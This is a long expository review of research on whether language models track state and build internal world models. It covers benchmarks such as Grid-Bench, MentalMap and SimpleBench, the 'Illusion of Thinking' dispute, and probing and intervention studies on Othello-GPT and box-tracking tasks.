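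Cell counts need a baseline too, just as unchanged boxes need their own score in the seven-box task. After 64 events, about 51% of cells have their starting value, so a program that copied the starting grid would get that share right. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 52.4%, and fewer than half of its readable grids were better than a copy, so it had effectively lost track of the scene. GPT-5.6 Sol beat copying in 180 of its 191 readable grids, most of which were not perfect, so even its failures usually contained many correct updates.

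Xu and colleagues also checked whether a solver could ignore the early part of a history. They ran a program that made all the single-cell changes but skipped all other operations in the first half of the 64 events. It produced the right final grid for only three of the 192 problems, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 25 perfect grids can't have come from following only the recent events.

### Whether mistakes become more frequent

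Even a low, constant error rate per event would make accuracy fall over a long history, because errors compound. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event. If every event carried that same risk of error, independently of the others, it would be right 68% of the time after eight events and 5% after 64. It actually scored 76% and 13%, so its overall decline doesn't imply that tracking breaks down at some point.

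That average combines very different tasks. On the task that replaces a value near a point, GPT-5.6 Sol got 22 of 24 grids right after eight events. At a constant error rate per event, it would have got about 12 right after 64 events, but it got none, so its mistakes became more frequent as the history grew. On recolouring, it got 21 right after eight events and 16 after 64, compared with about eight at a constant error rate.

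Accuracy also fell more in three and four dimensions than in two as histories grew longer. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 62, 60 and 61 of 64 problems in two, three and four dimensions after one event, but 49, 21 and 17 after 16 events. The grids were nearly equal in size, but a cell has 3.75 neighbours on average in the two-dimensional grid and six in the four-dimensional one, so an update involves more cells in four dimensions. Each coordinate is also longer to write.

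The test conditions probably lowered these scores. The models had no tools, so they could not write a program to apply the rules. The prompt also told them to "keep deliberation concise" and save room for the answer, which may have discouraged them from writing out the steps needed to follow a long history. The six models didn't include the strongest of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, and nobody tested people on the same problems.

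### Turning round in a described room

When an observer in a kitchen turns around, a fridge that was on their right is now on their left. A solver who knows the layout only has to work out the new directions, but one who has stored the phrase "the fridge is on the right" has to replace it.

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, included questions of this kind in MentalMap, a test based on written descriptions of 100 computer-generated houses. The questions have six levels, which cover, in order, simple facts about an object, relations around one landmark, relations among several objects, changes of viewpoint, the effects of actions, and a structured list of everything in the scene and what contains it. Pan and colleagues wrote the questions in English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Arabic, Thai and German, and tested 13 models.

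DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answering in English, scored 89% on simple facts and 26% on viewpoint. (The paper's text gives the viewpoint score as about 23%, but its tables give 26.4%.) Its score rose again to 57% on the effects of actions, a later level, so viewpoint seems to be a particular difficulty rather than one step in a steady increase in difficulty.

Scores often dropped sharply between simple facts and viewpoint, but not always. Pan and colleagues write that no model, in any language where it scored over 40% on simple facts, reached half of that score on viewpoint, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41% on simple facts and 29% on viewpoint in Korean, and Gemma-2-9B scored 42% and 26% in German. The study has no scores on simple facts for GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5-Flash, so their drops can't be calculated from it.

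Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason first raised its viewpoint score from 10% to 43%, and the 26% in the main results matches the average of the two. The model evidently made much better use of the same description when it wrote out intermediate steps. But Qwen2.5-7B lost 16 points with the same instruction.

One type of viewpoint question has a yes-or-no answer, and its scores look odd. Qwen2.5-7B got 90% of these questions right in English but 3% or less in six other languages. SmolLM2, a very small model, got all of them right in Arabic and Thai and almost none in the other languages. Guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions would get about half right. Scores near zero suggest that the answer key was mostly "yes" or mostly "no", or that the scoring program couldn't recognise some correct answers. Leaving this type out lowered the viewpoint scores by three points on average and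 didn't remove the drop.

Translations also test whether a model does equally well on equivalent descriptions. The houses are the same in every language, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on simple facts fell from 89% in English to 55% in German and 46% in Arabic. It scored 95% when a structured list replaced the prose. A model that built the same record from every description would have had similar scores. But some of the difference may come from vocabulary, because the model could understand the scene and still give an object a name that the scoring program didn't accept.

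### What the volunteers' zeros mean

Pan and colleagues also gave some of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language. The volunteers typed their answers and could not take notes or draw a plan. They scored between 35% and 45% on the effects of actions, depending on the language, and 0% on viewpoint in all eight languages.

People can imagine a room from another side, so a low score on these questions doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a world model. Pan and colleagues think the volunteers and the models both had trouble because a long description of a room overloads working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind while using it.

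That is a reasonable explanation for the people's results, but memory alone can't explain the zeros, because the sample included yes-or-no questions and anyone who guessed at those should have got some right. Volunteers also skipped some of the viewpoint questions, which the scorers counted as wrong. The sample leaned towards harder questions, so these results don't show that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 26% on the full set, was better than people.

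The same low score can also have different causes. A language model can refer to the whole description while it answers, and a model that reasons in writing has something close to a notepad, which the volunteers did not have. Pan and colleagues predict that giving models an external place for notes would raise their average viewpoint score from about 14% to between 35% and 50%, while hardly changing their scores on simple facts. They have not yet run that experiment, which would be a good test of the memory explanation, particularly if people also had a place for notes.

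People do much better than models on some tests that show a scene. On SSoN, a test from Princeton that uses photographs, people scored 83.3% and the best model 39.7%. Limits on human memory can't explain this gap, since they would lower people's scores. But a model can also fail by misreading a photograph, so the gap doesn't show how much of the trouble comes from reasoning about space.

### The same maze in two formats

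An equivalent description can also use a different format. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same mazes both as a list of connections and as a grid of characters. In the list, "(0,0) <--> (0,1)" means that those two cells are connected by an open path. In the grid, "#" is a wall and "." is an open path. The models had to give a path from one corner to the opposite one.

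The table shows accuracy on 50 mazes of each size when the models reasoned step by step first.

| Model | 5×5, connections | 5×5, characters | 7×7, connections | 7×7, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% |

For three of the models, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use methods tied to one format and don't build a robust model of the maze. A solver that turned both descriptions into the same internal map would find the path equally well from either.

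But a solver can also have good maps and be bad at reading one kind of description. A list of connections states which moves are possible. With the character grid, a model has to work out which characters are above and below each other from text that runs left to right. A person hearing the characters read out one at a time would find this hard too.

The scores on the character grids are also suspiciously alike. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini differed by 56 points on the 5×5 lists but by only two on the grids. Perhaps the same few mazes were easy for every model, or the scoring may have rejected many good answers. A path counted as correct only if it exactly matched one reference path, even though the mazes had loops and often more than one workable route. In the paper's examples, walls also take up cells in the character grid but not in the list, so a model might number the cells differently.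 The study doesn't establish which of these explains the similarity.

On the 5×5 mazes, the instruction to reason helped Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat with both formats, though much more with lists. It helped Gemini-2.5-Flash only when the maze was given as a list of explicit connections, raising the share it solved from 8% to 86%. Gemini solved 34% of the mazes drawn with characters, with or without the instruction.

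In another experiment, the models answered four questions about distances in one maze, and the fourth was identical to the first. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini worked out the repeated answer from the beginning, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that models don't accumulate knowledge of a maze. Repeating the work is weak evidence of this, since careful people also redo a calculation to check it. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was using its previous analysis.

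### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about declining accuracy began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually bigger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

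The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room to write more. Giving them a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped, which suggests the difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure rather than discovering it.

In the river crossing puzzle, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and rules restrict who may be left with whom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but it failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of river crossing in training.

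*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that listed Alex Lawsen and Anthropic's model Claude Opus as authors, appeared within days. Its first main objection was that models had to write out every move, and long solutions don't fit in the space allowed. Its second was that the river crossings with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three people, so the Apple study had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. The reply also reported that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

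The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, so the results for six or more pairs are meaningless. But models also failed with three pairs, and that puzzle can be solved. The objection about the token limit is right only for the largest towers. If each move takes about ten tokens, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, well within the Apple study's limit of 64,000, while 15 disks need over 300,000. Models were already failing at around eight to ten disks. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

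The computer program shows that a model knows the procedure, since nobody could write it otherwise. But writing it doesn't require knowing where any disk is after 400 moves, because the computer that runs the program keeps track of that.

A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025), tried to separate these explanations by letting models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. They still had trouble at about eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the only cause. When given only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved some with over 100 pairs. Much of the apparent collapse on that puzzle therefore came from including crossings that can't be solved.

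Even the real failures could come from a low error rate per move. A solver with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, would finish the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only about 36% of the time. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in that many moves, especially without disks to look at.

### When more reasoning helps less than a tool

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tried to find the point at which a model loses track of the state during long reasoning. In their main test, the model has to rearrange a row of items by swapping neighbours. For instance, it can turn B A D C into A B C D by swapping the first two items and then the last two. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

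GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Across 12 models, the depth at which accuracy fell below half ranged from 19 to 31. On puzzles deeper than 20 steps, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could use a program that finds the solution.

Guo and colleagues argue that a model's error rate rises as its reasoning gets longer, because its attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to look back at earlier text) becomes spread over more material. They write the chance of a mistake at step d as

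ε(d) = ε₀ + cd

where ε₀ is the starting error rate and c is how much it grows with each step. The chance of getting all d steps right is then roughly exp(−ε₀d − cd²/2). For GPT-4o, they fitted a starting rate of 2% and an increase of 0.1 percentage points per step. This gives a 50% chance of a perfect sequence at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, the chance at that depth would still be about 64%, and it would not reach 50% until about 34 steps.

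The fit and some of the Grid-Bench results support a rising error rate. The cause is less certain, because the deeper puzzles also require more planning, and the extra mistakes might come from choosing the wrong swap rather than losing track of the items' order. The program solves the entire puzzle, so it takes over the planning as well as the tracking. The gap of about 50 points is therefore an upper limit on how much a perfect record of the state would help. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable tool might help less.

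The paper goes further and claims that long reasoning causes the failures, but its own experiments don't support this very well. When Guo and colleagues encouraged the models to reason for longer, accuracy barely changed, rising by about one percentage point. Telling the models how many swaps the solution needed raised accuracy by four to seven points.

They also suggest that the limit is built into the design of these models, partly because extra training on ideal solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. That experiment used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 5,000 examples, so a larger model or more training might have done better. The limit of about 30 steps isn't general, since GPT-5 kept a correct running total over more than 2,100 words in experiments by Sinha and colleagues. But a running total is a single number, which is much less to remember than a permutation of 16 items or a grid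 of 256 cells. How far a model gets seems to depend on how much it has to update at each step, as well as on the number of steps.

### Small memory or no model

If a model handles single changes reliably and its first mistakes are small, limited working memory is the better explanation for a decline in accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern on Grid-Bench. It was right 95% of the time after one event. After 16 events, it got 105 grids wrong, but 62 of those had at most five wrong cells out of about 256. A system with no representation of the grid would be unlikely to come that close.

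A direct test would stop after every eight events and give the model the correct grid. If the model struggles only with long histories, it should do about as well on events 9 to 16 as it did on the first eight. If it does much worse, the cause must be something else, such as later grids being harder. Neither Grid-Bench nor the study of permutations included this comparison.

A missing world model is a more plausible explanation when a model fails with very little to remember. GPT-5.4 Mini got only 36% of grids right after a single event, which a long history can't explain, although most of its mistakes there were small too. The most useful test of viewpoint changes would involve two or three objects and one turn. If a model could write out its steps and still failed such questions in several wordings, limited memory would be an unlikely explanation. MentalMap's descriptions of furnished houses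 are much more demanding, so the models' low scores and the volunteers' zeros don't settle whether the models lack a world model.

A drop in accuracy between formats needs a different check. A tester could ask the model to turn the character grid into a list of connections before asking for a path through the maze. If the list is wrong, the model has misread the maze, and a bad path is weak evidence about whether it can represent one. If the list is right and the model solves the maze from its own list but not from the grid, it had the ability but didn't use it when given the grid.

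Sceptics can still call a system unreliable if it loses track after eight events, and that is a good reason to give it a tool or a written record. With that help it may reason well, just as a person who loses track of the pieces after 30 moves of blindfold chess may play perfectly well with a board.

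## Whether a model keeps track of the scene internally

A language model that answers a riddle correctly may have updated an internal record of the scene after every sentence, or it may have kept no such record and worked out the answer from the text when it reached the question. Both methods can give the same answer, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by looking inside the model.

### Reading and editing activations

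As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To test whether the activations record where an apple is, a researcher can run the model on many stories, save the activations and train a probe to predict the apple's location from them, using its true location as the label. The researcher then tests the probe on new stories, giving it only the activations.

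The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible location. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. If the activations were just a compressed copy of the story, a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the apple's location itself, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the language model had done so. Researchers therefore often run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison, since its activations also carry traces of the text.

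Even a simple and accurate probe shows only that the information is in the model. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, a 2022 thesis, points out that the model may not use it. Similarly, a mechanic can tell from a warm bonnet that a car has just been driven, though the car doesn't use that warmth.

To test whether a model uses the information, researchers edit its activations and check whether its answer changes. This is similar to using a minimal pair, except that they change the activations instead of the question. Suppose they edit the activations so that the probe now places the apple in Box 2. If the model then says that Box 2 contains the apple, its answer depends on what they edited.

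### Text worlds and beakers

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) applied both methods to two early language models, BART and T5. Kim and Schuster later reanalysed the study's results on beakers, but it also used text adventure games. In one example, a chest contains only an old key and the player picks it up. The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't say so.

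A linear probe classified each fact about the scene as true, false or unknown. The probe on T5 got every fact right in 53.8% of scenes, compared with 11.3% for the best probe on an untrained network and 9.7% for assuming that nothing had changed since the start. Li and colleagues had trained T5 further on these games, but without that training the probe still got every fact right in 38.9% of scenes. Much of the information it recovered therefore came from T5's earlier training on ordinary text.

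They then edited T5's activations using two texts that began with the same beaker contents. One text described draining the first beaker, and the other described draining the second. They took the activations for the first text and replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second text. The edited activations should represent both beakers as empty, which neither text had described. With these activations, T5 produced a next instruction that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts.

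This is good evidence that T5 used what it represented about the beakers. It is weaker evidence of state tracking, because each beaker took only one instruction to empty. The edit might have carried over only the fact that the second beaker had been drained, not a running record of its contents. Kim and Schuster's reanalysis makes this explanation more plausible, since the beaker probe nearly always failed when it had to combine the starting contents with later changes.

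### A board that nobody described

A stronger result came from the board game Othello, which is played on an eight-by-eight grid with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a straight line between it and another of the player's own. The player then turns over the trapped discs. A single move can change several squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

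In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares where players had put discs, such as E3 and D3, and the model had to predict the next one. The data didn't include the rules or mention a board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

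Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that start with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

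The researchers intervened by changing one square of the board represented in the model's activations, for example turning the disc on E6 from white to black. They adjusted the activations gradually until the probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this at each later layer, because otherwise the model could partly restore the old board from its activations for earlier moves. The new board allowed different legal moves. If the model had kept predicting the old ones, it would have made 2.68 errors on average, counting moves wrongly included or left out. After the edit, it averaged 0.12 errors. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

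In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that she was not impressed at first, because the nonlinear probes might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. The comparison with an untrained network makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since training could have made the list of moves easier to read without producing a representation of the board.

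Mitchell took the claim more seriously after Neel Nanda and collaborators found that linear probes worked if discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black and white. A white disc that is never flipped therefore changes label after every move. These labels suit the task because one rule for finding legal moves then works for both players. With them, linear probes were right 99.5% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that adding a vector to the activations was enough to change the model's internal board and control its moves. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove these results and failed.

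The episode also shows that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is missing from the model. The first linear probes failed, even though the model represented the board in a simple form, because the researchers had labeled the board in terms that didn't match that representation.

### One board or many local rules

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Othello-GPT a compelling example of a model that internally represents something outside itself. Others accept that the model represents the Othello board but question how it works out the board's state. In mid-2024, a group of student researchers reported that the model seemed to use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a small part of the board.

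One neuron, for example, follows a rule that applies when somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the model towards labelling B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. The rule ignores whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it can be wrong, and other rules then have to correct it. It also applies only to these squares, so the model needs separate rules for the same pattern elsewhere. Mitchell compares such a collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well without a simple account of how they move, and doubts that the rules would transfer to a ten-by-ten board.

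In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules automatically and found short ones that accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. To check that these neurons mattered, they switched off the ones linked to a particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. On most of the board, the probability of that move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the model could still predict the move in most cases, so it must have other ways of doing so.

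Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found more unity in the board itself. Ordinary linear probes treat it as 192 unrelated facts, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee and colleagues instead gave each square a vector r and each label a vector f, and calculated the score for label c on square s as

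score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

where B is a table of numbers calculated from the model's activations at that point in the game. The same vector for "mine" has to work on every square. This probe was still 99% accurate, with little more than half as many adjustable values as the linear probes, and edits made with it changed the predicted moves correctly. The vectors for the squares also reflected the rows and columns of the board, which nobody had described to the model.

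These findings are compatible, because one is about how the model calculates the board and the other is about the form of the result. Many local rules can together produce a single well-organised board. That board still counts as a world model if the term means a representation the system updates and uses. It doesn't meet Mitchell's stricter standard, which also requires a world model to be abstract and easy to use for new questions.

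The local rules may explain why Othello-GPT isn't perfect. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves. This was low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58. A program that applied the real rules would give illegal moves no probability. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move had broken, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the model uses that information.

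### How language models answer questions about boxes

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, whereas Tang and colleagues used the task with seven numbered boxes to study models trained on ordinary text and code. They ran most of their experiments on CodeLlama-13B and checked many of the results on Llama-3.1-70B and some on the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

They first looked for a record of the whole scene. The earlier example ends "Box 1 contains the", and the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. They trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in from the activations for that last word, "the". If the model had a complete record, these probes should have placed the brain in Box 4 and the book in Box 5. They trained a second set to predict only whether each object was in Box 1.

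The probes for the whole scene were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the story, compared with about 12% by chance. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 90%, where chance was 50%. A third set easily identified which objects the story had mentioned. So when the model answered, it had information about the queried box, but the probes could not reliably recover the contents of the others.

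The 90% accuracy overstates how well the model kept track of what was in the queried box, because most objects are not in that box and "no" is usually the right answer. The probes detected only 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they labeled as in the box were actually there.

A record might have existed earlier in the text, so Tang and colleagues also probed the models at the box number in each operation. Of the objects these probes placed in a box, only 13% were really there for CodeLlama and 15% for Llama. But all the probes were linear, and the Othello results show that such probes can miss a record if researchers look for it in the wrong form. The finding that there is no running record is therefore less certain than the finding that the model gathers information about a box when asked about it.

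Once the model had identified which box to consider, it seems to have gathered the relevant facts in parallel rather than applying the changes one at a time. The box's earlier and final contents were readable in about the same layers. If the model had applied the changes in order, the original contents should have been readable in early layers, the contents after the first change in later ones, and so on.

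Interventions showed how the model identifies an object that somebody has put into a box. Some parts of the model locate the relevant position in the text, and others then copy the object's name from there. When Tang and colleagues copied in activations from a different story, the model answered with the object at the matching position in the current story. The process was much the same for objects in the opening description and objects added later.

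The model handles removal differently. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", it attaches a tag to the word "jar" that makes it less likely to name the jar in an answer about any box. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag from the activations for "jar", the model could list the jar again. Erasing similar information at the box number had no such effect. The model had recorded that the jar was gone, but it did not use information about which box the jar came from.

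This works on the original test because each object appears only once, so an object removed from its box is no longer anywhere in the scene. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail when this wasn't true and wrote 300 items for each of three situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
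| Two objects share a name | There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The removal names the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| The object comes back | The peach is in Box 1. Remove it from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is the clearest failure. Nothing has happened to Box 3, so it still contains a jar and a pill, but CodeLlama usually left out the pill. Erasing the tag brought the pill back in 73% of these cases, which confirms that the tag was the main cause. The second situation is less clear, because a person might assume the writer had made a mistake and meant Box 3.

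The larger model made fewer of these mistakes and almost none when an object came back, so its method was less crude. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and in these experiments they answered without a chain of thought. They were also not very good at the task. Accuracy varied with the number of changes to the box, and in the format used for most of the experiments, CodeLlama got at most 23% of answers completely right and Llama at most 56%. Stronger models may track the boxes differently, and nobody has repeated these experiments on the leading models of 2026.

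The contrast with Othello-GPT probably comes from what each model needs to know to make its predictions. Any square on an Othello board can affect which moves are legal, so a model that predicts legal moves benefits from knowing the whole board after every move. A transformer reading a story about boxes doesn't need to know what is in every box, because it can look back at the whole text when somebody asks about one of them. A person with a printed copy of the story could also scan the page for "Box 1" and ignore the other boxes, but a careful person, unlike the model, would notice which pill had gone.

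### Two routes to the same corner

Probes and interventions need access to a model's activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs only the model's predictions. The test works because a state determines what can happen next. If you walk one block east and then one block north, you reach the same corner as somebody who walked north first and then east, and you can both take the same streets from there. A model that tracks the state should therefore accept the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state, and at least some different ones after sequences that lead to different states.

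Checking only that each next step is legal is a much weaker test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

The main experiment used records of taxi trips in Manhattan, converted into lists of directions, to train transformers to predict the next turn. The street map had 4,580 intersections. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that allowed for varying traffic, and some from random routes. The table shows how each kind of model did on the usual tests, the new test of whether it treated different routes to the same place alike, and routes with forced detours.

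| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same place treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Varying traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

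The model trained on shortest routes did very well on the usual measures. It found the true shortest route for 97% of the trips it tried, and a probe could usually identify its location. But it seldom treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, and when one in ten of its turns was replaced with a random legal one, it almost never produced a valid route. The probe clearly found information that the model didn't use reliably.

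Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the model's directions. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map had streets with impossible orientations and streets that crossed above others. A map reconstructed from correct directions, with random mistakes added at the same rate, looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional mistakes by a model with an accurate map don't explain the result on their own.

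Still, that model handled detours well. It produced valid routes 97% of the time when random turns replaced half of its own, and 74% of the time when they replaced three-quarters. The test of equivalence is strict. A model fails on a pair of routes if it accepts even one continuation after the first route but rejects it after the second, so it can fail often and still have a map good enough for most journeys.

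Training on random sequences helped in Othello too. The model trained on random games passed the tests of equivalence and difference. One trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as unexpected moves appeared. Expert games cover far fewer situations, so a model can predict them without learning the whole board. These results support the sceptics' worry that a model can predict familiar sequences well despite a poor grasp of the state, but they also show that broader training can fix much of the problem.

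Vafa and colleagues tried the same idea on general language models, with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information to fix the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its judgments about what could follow matched only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models scored 53%. These models are old, and there seem to be no results for current reasoning models.

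### From orbits to forces

A model may also have a representation that works for the task it learned and is useless for a closely related one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law of gravity gives as

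F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had found this law should have needed only a few examples. Instead, its forces were poor and followed a nonsensical formula, which changed with the data it was working on.

To test for such failures more generally, Vafa and colleagues used many small, artificial tasks. In the simplest version, they randomly label every state 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled sequences, and see how it labels the rest. Over many repeats, two sequences that lead to the same state should get the same label, and two that lead to different states should often get different ones. In Othello, the models tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. This grouping matched what the models were trained to predict, but it lost differences that would matter later in the game.

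The experiment on forces shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee a representation the model can use for new questions. It doesn't show that the model fails to represent where the planets are. Kepler described their orbits very accurately without knowing about gravity, and a model can represent the planets' positions without representing what pulls them. For the riddles, the result suggests asking about the same scene in several ways. After the story about the keys in the coat, a tester could ask where the keys are, whether their owner can get into the house, and what the staff at the cleaner's might find.

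### When the state is on the page

Many current models write out their reasoning, which can include the state of the scene. A model working on the boxes might write "Box 1: peach, watch" after one event and "Box 1: peach, watch, apple" after the next. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because some of the signals that link objects to boxes get weaker as the story gets longer, and with written updates the model only has to keep track over a short stretch of text.

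Whether this counts as a world model depends partly on what "internal" means. The written state is outside the activations, but the model can update it and use it. In LeCun's notation, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), the text records the state s, and the model must supply f, the knowledge of what each action does. Someone who cares mainly about what a system can do will therefore count the model and its notes together, as they would for a person who solves a problem on paper.

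A sceptic can reply that a model that needs to write down the contents of seven boxes has not shown that it can keep track of them internally, which was the ability in doubt. Marcus complained that GPT-2 had no internal model. The notes may also have little to do with the answer, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights for the easy river crossing but did not use the total in its plan.

Researchers can easily test this second objection by editing the model's written notes, for example changing "apple" to "clock", and letting it continue. If the model then answers that Box 1 contains the clock, its answer depends on the notes. If it still answers "apple", it may have gone back to the original story, or it may have a separate record in its activations. Either would be a sensible way to catch a mistake, so a model that ignores a false note isn't necessarily worse at tracking the scene.

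Another approach is to make models better at reporting the state. The 2022 thesis added descriptions of the state to the training text, so that researchers could later ask the model for the state in words instead of training a probe to read it. This works best when it is clear in advance which facts matter. A list of contents is a complete record for the boxes, but for the marble and the upturned cup, the model also has to work out what the text leaves out. If it writes "marble: in the cup" after somebody lifts the cup, its later notes will wrongly place the marble in the microwave along with the cup.

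## Human baselines, ambiguous questions and small samples

The sceptics' case depends on people finding these riddles easy. A model's wrong answer is much less striking if many people give the same one. Human results are available from nine people, who averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, and from a poll in which about 10,000 people answered the car wash riddle.

### Nine people on SimpleBench

The SimpleBench Team calls its nine participants a small sample. A summary of the team's technical report describes them as native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. Each answered 25 questions, and their scores averaged 83.7%. Together they covered all 204 questions then in the test. The team asked them to spend about three minutes on each question, let them use pen and paper, and warned them to expect wordplay and other traps.

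Nine sets of 25 make 225 answers, so most questions had only one human answer. If that answer was wrong, the question might be hard or badly worded, or the person might have made a careless mistake. The test now has 213 questions. If the team added nine of them later, nobody in the sample saw those nine.

The leaderboard also lists a highest human score of 95.4%. That score isn't possible on 25 questions, since 24 right would be 96% and 23 would be 92%, so that person may have answered a different number of questions. The best score from nine short tests mostly reflects luck. If all nine people had an 83.7% chance of getting each question right, there would still be a 47% chance that at least one of them got 24 or more out of 25.

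The human baseline has also changed. In an earlier article for Freethink, Philip reported it as 92%, based on a handful of people who were more motivated and curious than average. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6%, below that group but above the later one.

### The margin of error

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Claude Fable 5, p is 0.819 and n is 213, so the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points. This is an upper estimate, because averaging five runs removes some of the random variation. The model's 81.9% is 1.8 points below the human 83.7%, a gap well under one standard error. A 95% interval for the model runs from about 77% to 87%, so even if the human figure were exact, the gap wouldn't show that people do better than the model.

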